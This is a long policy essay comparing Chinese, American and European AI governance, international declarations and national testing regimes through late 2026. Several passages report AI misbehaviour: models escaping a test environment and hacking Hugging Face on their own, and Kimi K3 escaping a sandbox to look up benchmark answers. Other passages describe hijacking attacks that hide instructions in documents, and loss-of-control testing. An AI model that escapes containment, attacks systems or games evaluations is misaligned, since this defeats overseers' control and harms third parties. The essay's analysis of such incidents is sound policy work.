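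The approaches would differ in practice if, for example, a city police force wanted to use cameras to identify everyone at a demonstration. In the EU, the police would have to show that their plan fell within a narrow exception to a ban. A country that had ratified the convention would have to respect people's privacy and their access to public debate, unless it could invoke national security. The Initiative's privacy clause opposes the "illegal collection" of personal information, which would not help the demonstrators if local law allowed the cameras. Under its sovereignty clause, a foreign supplier of the cameras should comply with that law.

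China promised poorer countries an equal right to AI, while Biden offered them advice. His order told officials to write a guide to using AI in development and a global research agenda, and to consider conditions outside the United States. Both documents could be useful to a health ministry, but neither would give it computing power. China's offer was more attractive, and it was also easier to make because China did not have the most advanced chips to share in 2023.

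The two governments also meant different things by international cooperation. The Initiative calls for rules based on consensus among all countries. Biden told the State Department to improve allies' "understanding of existing and planned AI-related guidance and policies of the United States", and to encourage them to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made. This invites allies to adopt American rules, which is what Beijing complains about, although the invitation is reasonable if the rules are good.

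Legal force does not clearly separate China's approach from Western ones. The G7 code is voluntary, like the Initiative, and Britain's model testing depended on companies' consent. China already had binding domestic rules on generative AI while the EU was still negotiating its own. Triolo thought that Beijing had arguably moved ahead of other governments, particularly the US government, by building a set of specific tools instead of attempting a sweeping law.

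### Principles they share

Chinese and Western officials agreed on much in 2023. All of them wanted stricter treatment for riskier AI. China called for "tiered and category-based management", the G7 for a "risk-based approach", and the convention's negotiators for measures that reflect how severe and likely the harm is. The Initiative, the G7 code and the Declaration all support making AI easier to explain. All these texts include privacy and non-discrimination in some form, and China's list of forbidden grounds for bias includes ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender.

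They also agreed that people should stay in charge of AI. The Initiative's phrase "always remains under human control" is stronger than the Declaration's "appropriate human oversight". Biden's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception. The Initiative and the G7 code both warn against terrorists' use of AI and ask developers to make their systems traceable.

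This agreement has practical value because engineers can work on many of these problems without settling a political argument. A test that measures whether a model gives useful instructions for making nerve gas should work as well in Shanghai as in London. Agreement becomes harder when officials must decide which systems belong in the top tier. EU legislators included software for ranking job applicants, while Chinese regulators require special filings for services that can influence public opinion. A model that passes a European test for discrimination could fail a Chinese test on socialist values. Biden's threshold would have covered either kind of system only if it was also extremely large.

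### Values or position?

One explanation for these differences is that democracies and one-party states want different things from AI. Another is that each government defends principles that suit its position, since the United States controls key technology and China needs it. If the first explanation is right, democracies that lack advanced AI should side with Washington on access, and China's views should stay the same as its own technology improves. If the second is right, poorer democracies should want access too, and China should become more protective of its technology as it improves.

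The evidence mostly suggests that countries' views on access and open source depend on their position in AI development rather than their type of government. China's General Assembly resolution on AI capacity had far too many co-sponsors for them all to be autocracies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultations before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Whatever its political system, a government that lacks computing power has a reason to want more of it.

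China's behaviour is also consistent with this account. In November 2023, Triolo suggested that Beijing might answer the new chip rules with "further restrictions on critical minerals", a trade in which China is the powerful supplier. "Further" implies that China already had such restrictions, which a government opposed to supply-chain barriers on principle would not have imposed. China's 2025 Action Plan limited the call for open technology to "non-sensitive" technology, after Chinese models had improved a great deal. Both examples are what one would expect from a country whose position was changing, but neither proves the motive. The mineral restrictions could be retaliation, and the caution about open source could reflect real worries about misuse.

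China does, however, have technology of its own. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN's scientific panel that put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. China is far behind the United States but far ahead of the countries it speaks for, so it can sincerely resent American controls and still have reasons to keep some of its own technology to itself.

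The Communist Party's concern about political control explains the Initiative's treatment of rights and the order of its warnings much better than China's position in AI does. A poor democracy may want more chips, but it gains nothing by leaving human rights out of a text on AI. Nor does a shortage of chips explain why Chinese officials would put a warning about interference in other countries' "social systems and social order" ahead of one about terrorists. Political values seem to have shaped the convention too, since its negotiators expected to extend cooperation to "other States that share the same values".

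The EU is an imperfect test of whether values explain the difference. It is democratic and depends heavily on American AI, and its legislators wrote about fundamental rights rather than technological monopolies, which seems to support that explanation. But European companies had less to complain about, because they could buy the advanced chips that Chinese companies could not. A democracy that Washington had cut off from those chips would be a better test, but none existed in 2023.

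Washington therefore could not accept the clauses on access and supply chains because of the two countries' relative positions in the AI market, while the gap over rights reflects different values. The disagreement over access and supply chains is more urgent but also more likely to change. If Chinese companies came to lead in some area of AI, Beijing might favour export controls and American companies might ask for equal access. Such a change would do much less to settle whether citizens have rights that their own government must respect.

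### What became of the Western texts

The convention opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, to which the EU does not belong. China has not signed. The Council may invite countries that did not negotiate the convention to join it, according to a European Commission (2025) proposal on ratification, but Beijing would have to accept a treaty written with its kind of surveillance and censorship in mind.

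The Hiroshima code remains in place but gets less political attention. The G7 added a framework for companies to report how they apply the code, and updated that framework in May 2026. When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the next month, the heads of several AI companies joined them for lunch, but the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their final texts, according to Tanner and colleagues.

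The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but legislators have postponed its most demanding part. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The company with the software for ranking job applicants therefore has sixteen more months to meet the high-risk rules.

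The European Commission attributed the delay to the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies need to comply and authorities need to check compliance. If the duties had been enforced without these standards, companies trying to comply would have had to guess what was required. But the delay also makes job applicants and borrowers wait longer for the promised protection. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

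The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment also added a ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators acted after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

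Sunak's government founded Britain's testing institute. He lost the election of July 2024, but his Labour successors kept the institute under its new name. Britain also signed the Council of Europe's convention that September.

Biden's order was the shortest-lived, lasting less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A few days later, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's.

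## The American case against global AI rules since 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so American developers no longer had to report their largest training runs or red-team results to the government. His officials later wrote in the national strategy, reproduced as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Supporters objected to Biden's whole outlook, which *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls "fundamentally fear-based".

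Three weeks after the revocation, Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He mainly criticized Europe, objecting to the EU's rules on online content and to its privacy law, which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He also warned governments to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, because the rules may protect its market position.

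Vance said that buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He cited CCTV and 5G equipment as examples but did not name China. He still wanted "international regulatory regimes", provided they helped companies to create AI technology. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement and that the United States did not.

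The Action Plan followed in July 2025, with a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and two bodies that deal with telecoms and internet addresses. American officials complained that too many international efforts on AI had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with un-American "cultural agendas", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last complaint is about China, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so some of the criticism was aimed at America's allies.

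Under the plan, the United States would argue harder inside these bodies. The law firm Steptoe read this as a call for robust American participation, since China might otherwise take America's place. Officials also accepted much of what Biden's government had agreed to at Bletchley. They wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", that the most powerful models may help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that the government should test for such risks.

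### The speeches to the United Nations

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that he wanted to minimise the role of international bodies rather than lead them.

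In a statement that year to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington argued the UN was the wrong venue. Beijing also appeals to sovereignty but wants the UN to host the international discussion.

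American analysts disagreed about how much had changed. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Michael Depp called the Action Plan "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down". He wrote that the United States had long doubted that the UN should make enforceable rules for AI, and had proposed vague codes of conduct, including one on military AI. The Stimson Center, another think tank, thought Kratsios had struck a different tone from earlier American statements to the Council. Depp is probably right about binding rules, which Biden's officials had not offered either. But Biden's government had agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that countries should study the danger together, and Kratsios seems very unlikely to sign such a statement.

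The American position hardened in 2026, with a partial exception in June. In February the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. That month Kratsios again rejected global governance at a summit in New Delhi, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026).

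Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said that those who warn about AI are the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years, and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He did add that "we have to be careful". The comparison with climate change is poor because Trump's claims about climate change are false, as Kovac points out, and even a mistaken climate forecast would not be evidence about AI.

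### The argument in its strongest form

A better case than Trump's can be put together from Vance's speech, the Action Plan and the writing of their supporters. It has four premises:

1. A democratic government that secretly breaks an agreement has to worry about courts, journalists and opposition parties, while an authoritarian government worries much less. Without inspections, a global rule therefore restrains mainly the countries that meant to keep it.
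2. Limits on the most advanced AI cost the leading country most, and the United States leads.
3. If all states help to write the rules, authoritarian states will use their share of the power to influence what AI may say and who may have it.
4. National law and American strength already protect people from the worst dangers, with police, courts and money behind them.

If all four are true, global rules would leave democracies less safe than they are now.

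If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, an American company that wanted to cheat would have to hide the run from its employees, auditors and prosecutors. A state laboratory in an authoritarian country could describe the same run as weather research. China signed the UNESCO text against mass surveillance but still conducts it, which is a reason to doubt that it would comply with a treaty on AI training.

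The same treaty would idle American machines first, because the United States has by far the most computing power. The R Street Institute argues that if regulation weakened Western companies, autocratic governments would "fill the void". Customers would then get Chinese products with China's limits on speech built in.

The premise about speech is the most convincing of the four. Beijing wants countries to stop the use of AI for disinformation, and most people would support that aim but disagree about how to define the word. In Paris, Vance distinguished protecting a child from an online predator from stopping an adult from reading an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation". Chinese regulators routinely block such opinions. A global rule on AI and disinformation would either leave the term undefined, and so achieve little, or adopt a definition that one side could not accept.

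The Action Plan argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will have later. American testers could find a dangerous ability early and prepare defences before a hostile government acquired it. Trump argued more briefly that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Two days after his UN speech, he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

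These premises are strongest against a central regulator with binding powers, which the UN does not have. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments state their views. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel deliberately made no policy recommendations in their first report. Kratsios could fairly reply that international bodies tend to grow and are easiest to stop when they are small. That would support limiting their powers, but it would hardly justify objecting to a scientific report.

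### Replies from allies

Before Trump's speech, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, warning that the technology could outpace people's ability to control it. Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported them. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Roberto Viola of the European Commission had warned of a "race to the bottom".

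Viola's warning directly counters the premise about slowing the leader. If every government relaxes its rules for fear that the others will, they may all end up with less safety than any of them wanted. A common rule would remove the reason to relax, but only if rivals obeyed it, so the worry about cheating remains. The allies also lack the power to carry out their own proposal, because a treaty without the United States and China would omit the two countries with most of the computing power. Europe can still regulate what American companies sell there.

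A speech by Pakistan's foreign minister at the Security Council that September further complicates the allies' position. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) took this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. Pakistan's concern is legitimate, but an American official could reasonably cite the speech as evidence that negotiators in a forum of 193 states would trade safety rules for access to chips.

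### Replies from researchers and AI companies

The day after Trump's speech, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Security Council for roughly what he had rejected. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," said Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

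Amodei's plan is the best available reply to the objection about cheating, because governments would not have to rely on promises about advanced AI until they could check them. Checking is difficult, however, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre far more easily than they can find out what somebody is training on them, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to show the other its best models. The plan therefore weakens the American argument without defeating it. It also does not address the argument about speech, since a ban on biological weapons requires no agreement about disinformation.

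Vance would say that Amodei and Altman are the kind of incumbents he warned about. Roytburg agrees that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the standards Amodei and Altman want. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the same meeting that he was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. But a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. Yoshua Bengio, who has no commercial model to protect, told the Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

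Delangue had a particular reason to attend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face on their own. When Delangue's team tried to defend the site with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. The incident is a problem for the view that existing law is enough, because prosecutors usually act after the damage and would struggle with a break-in that no human intended. But the case for international rules would be much stronger if the victim had been in another country. Here one American company's models attacked another company based largely in the United States, and Congress could require better containment without consulting any foreign government.

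### Replies from American critics

Several American critics share the administration's aim of beating China but think its method is bad. Vivek Chilukuri, at CNAS, saw a tension between calling publicly for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worried about depending on it. His colleague Geoff Gertz added that Trump's trade policy had led allies to question whether they could trust the United States as a partner. These criticisms are sound, but they concern how Washington treats its friends, and a more tactful administration could also reject global rules.

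CSIS describes China's support for UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership and gain soft power, especially as the United States withdraws from international bodies. This supports the administration's suspicion of Chinese motives, but it also suggests that American withdrawal helps China gain influence. The United States sent only a White House senior adviser to the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, the same month that 29 countries signed the agreement to found China's AI organisation. But Tanner and colleagues report that 34 nations had joined the United States in a June statement on the opportunities of AI, so Washington was not isolated.

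Axios (2025) raised a more practical worry, that after an AI disaster the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond. This is somewhat overstated, since other governments would hardly refuse American help, but they would have to improvise, and a warning channel is most useful if it exists before the emergency. The administration seems to have partly accepted this, because in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Such an arrangement needs no global regulator and gives no third country a say over American speech.

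### "That is China's position also"

On the morning of 24 September 2026, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi said beside him that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep its development "always under human control".

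Trump was right in a narrow sense. China had not backed the call for binding safety measures either, and scholars such as Qiao-Franco and van Beek doubt that it wants a binding treaty. In his sentence about human control, Xi did not propose a regulator, an inspection or a limit on any model, so neither president had to change anything to act consistently with it.

But the claim was wrong about Chinese policy, because China did not want to leave AI exactly where it was. It had founded an international AI organisation two months earlier and wanted a larger role for the UN. Xi also wanted to loosen American chip controls, the part of the existing arrangement that mattered most to him. According to Roytburg, this was among his main requests that week.

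Xi's phrase repeated a principle from the Initiative that Trump's post had left out. Roytburg suggests that the phrase echoed the speeches at the Security Council the day before, which let Beijing appear as the responsible party. It may have had that effect, but Xi did not need to borrow the words from those speeches.

Trump and Xi still differed when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A government could hold both views, but Trump was arguing against rules and Xi was stating a purpose that rules might serve, so it is very hard to argue that they held the same position.

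## Have China and the United States acted on what they signed?

Neither Trump nor Xi backed the call for binding rules on advanced AI in September 2026. But at Bletchley both countries had agreed to work domestically on risk-based policies, safety testing, expertise inside government and more openness from developers. The wording is too loose for anyone to prove a breach, but observers can check what each government has built since then and whether it deals with the catastrophic risks that the Declaration was mainly about.

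The US government has published far more than China has about what dangerous models can do. China has written more binding rules, but most of them address other dangers. Neither national government has published a standard on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control that a model must meet before release.

### Risk-based policies

China still addresses frontier risks mostly through guidance, and the Chinese text closest to the Declaration came from researchers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which companies can ignore without penalty. Under it, developers should set two thresholds for each serious danger. A model that reaches the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and no developer should release one that crosses the "red line". The laboratory then tested leading models for dangers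 such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. Some crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red one.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed legally binding export controls. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). These controls are much narrower than the American chip controls, but Beijing would be withholding technology from foreigners on security grounds, which it criticises Washington for doing. Chinese companies could still build such tools at home.

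Trump did not replace Biden's reporting duties with anything comparable until 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Trump expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. The scheme covers only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

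The government soon intervened more than the order suggests. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its new model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its public release. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few organisations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only".

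That is hard to check against the framework itself. The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Reporters have established that the framework leaves out open models and therefore does not cover the leading Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

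Holding back two leading American models is the strongest step either government is publicly known to have taken against a frontier risk. It is much less impressive as a policy, because companies and foreign governments cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it evenly. A later administration could also drop the policy without anyone knowing exactly what it had required.

### Safety testing

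Chinese chatbots must pass question tests before launch, but those tests have no pass mark for frontier risks. These risks come up mainly in voluntary tests. The most important tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In February 2026 it released a second version of its safety benchmark that included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT invited companies to register for that year's assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a company with a worrying model could presumably stay away.

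Some Chinese organizations have been frank about the risks they found. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

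The United States began with the US AI Safety Institute, which Raimondo announced at Bletchley and which became part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and tested a model with its British counterpart before the model's release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" and putting more weight on national security and competition with foreign AI.

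Testing continued after the change of name. CAISI made further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. They also point out that the June order gives NIST only a consultative role and does not say what officials should do with their 30 days of access. The intelligence and cybersecurity agencies may therefore test the same models separately, or CAISI may test them on the agencies' behalf. Either way, developers take part by agreement, although a company might hesitate to refuse after the Fable 5 affair.

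### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has also tested Chinese models. It did not need permission because their developers publish the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

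Its safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the 30 obviously malicious hacking requests the testers sent. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks on the software inside Google's Chrome browser, which were not obviously malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. The testers also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the AI reads, and none worked.

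CAISI tested the safeguards under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with their companies' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. The comparison fairly shows what a criminal could do with each model, but not how carefully Z.ai protects its own online service. It probably also understates the danger of GLM-5.2, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

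Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a newer model from Moonshot AI, also in Beijing. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

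In these results, the Chinese models had weaker protection, but the American models, tested with their filters off, were more dangerous. CAISI's evaluations also go beyond safety in the narrow sense. In November 2025 it published a "CCP alignment score" for an earlier Kimi model, which measured how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. Chinese regulators also test for political content, but a Chinese company must pass their test before it can launch.

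### Expertise inside government

China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues found that its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University, which supplies many of its experts. The researchers were most surprised by one member, a body under the industry ministry with much expertise in semiconductors but little in AI. They suggest it may handle administration or represent the interests of development alongside the safety experts.

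The association can represent China in talks with foreign institutes, including outside the United Nations, and can advise the government. It leaves testing to its members, three of which had done substantial testing by June 2025: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese officials can therefore draw on plenty of expertise, but no single body is responsible for examining frontier models before release. The network structure benefits the party, which does not have to choose among rival institutions. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, so the structure alone does not show a lack of commitment.

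The association raised the profile of AI safety in China. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned of misuse involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The international scientific report that Bengio (2026) chairs is the most direct product of the Bletchley summit, and China nominated a member of the advisory panel for its 2026 edition.

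American expertise is easier to find, and CAISI's published work demonstrates it. But the June order puts intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge of judging the most powerful models. They know more about hacking than standards agency staff but are much less likely to publish what they find.

### Openness from developers

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and an expanded version followed in July 2025. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It joined mostly Western companies in promising to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that Z.ai still had not published a framework, and neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

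The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The scores use the American university scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

| Company | Base | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
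| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

A company's nationality only roughly predicts its grade. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. But two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than xAI, and the lowest-scoring company was from the European Union, which has the strictest AI law.

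The grades are the judgements of seven expert reviewers, who each decided how much weight to give each indicator. One of them, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, so the others may do more than the reviewers could see. Moonshot was not in the sample. Some indicators, such as reporting to the G7 and signing the EU's code of practice, also suit Western companies better. But the institute says the Chinese ratings mostly reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, which suggests that reviewers gave the companies credit for Beijing's rules.

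Published safety test results are sparse, as the grades suggest. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it reported how well the model wrote code but, as CAISI noted, gave no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. State testers can disclose just as little. CAICT's benchmark has covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but its May 2025 update contained only results on hallucination, or made-up facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Chinese scientists publish much more. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over six months, but a paper about a method does not show whether a particular product is safe.

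American companies disclose more, and a California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That is more than the federal government has asked for since 2025. But the frameworks have become weaker in one important respect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

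### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest case of a Chinese company giving up some capability for safety is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept ordinary programming. AsiaOne quotes the company as saying it did not want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

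Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to find and exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Presumably, a model that gets much better at programming also gets better at breaking programs.

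But the numbers fit Moonshot's stated aim. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts kept Kimi K3.1 Pro from beating that score and giving attackers a better model than they could already download. The protection is weaker than it would be for a closed model, because a capable group could restore the missing material by training the weights further, and Moonshot cannot recall the weights.

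Moonshot's motives are less clear. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, and Moonshot was under pressure from Washington. Beijing published its draft export controls only a week before the launch, too late to have shaped the training, though Moonshot may have known what was coming. No published Chinese rule required the cuts. The cuts are good evidence that one Chinese developer takes misuse seriously, but weaker evidence that the government does.

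### Influence operations and surveillance exports

In the Initiative, China promises to oppose the use of AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries. The Declaration contains no such promise. China wrote this clause itself, so it is fair to hold the country to it.

In August 2023, two months before Xi announced the Initiative, Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a pro-China network and linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. AI soon made such operations cheaper to run. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a group it linked to China had spread suspected AI-generated audio before Taiwan's presidential election that January, including a fake endorsement by a businessman who had left the race. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles attacking the United States,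 some of which appeared in Latin American newspapers. Researchers are still finding cases, and Tanner and colleagues list a May 2026 report from a Montreal institute on Beijing's interference operations across the G7.

China denies interfering in other countries' affairs and says it is itself a victim of disinformation. These denials deserve some weight, because most of the attributions come from American companies that do not publish all their evidence, and a network can support the Chinese government without taking orders from it. Still, several companies have reached similar conclusions from different data. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. This supports a Chinese charge of hypocrisy, but the United States never agreed to the Initiative's clause.

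The Initiative does not oppose surveillance exports. In 2019 the scholar Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, especially Huawei, and 32 that used American technology. Chinese officials present such sales as normal trade that helps cities fight crime. A supplier that only obeys local law is keeping to the Initiative's sovereignty clause, but it is harder to say the same of one that helps a government spy. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

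### Is China's safety talk sincere?

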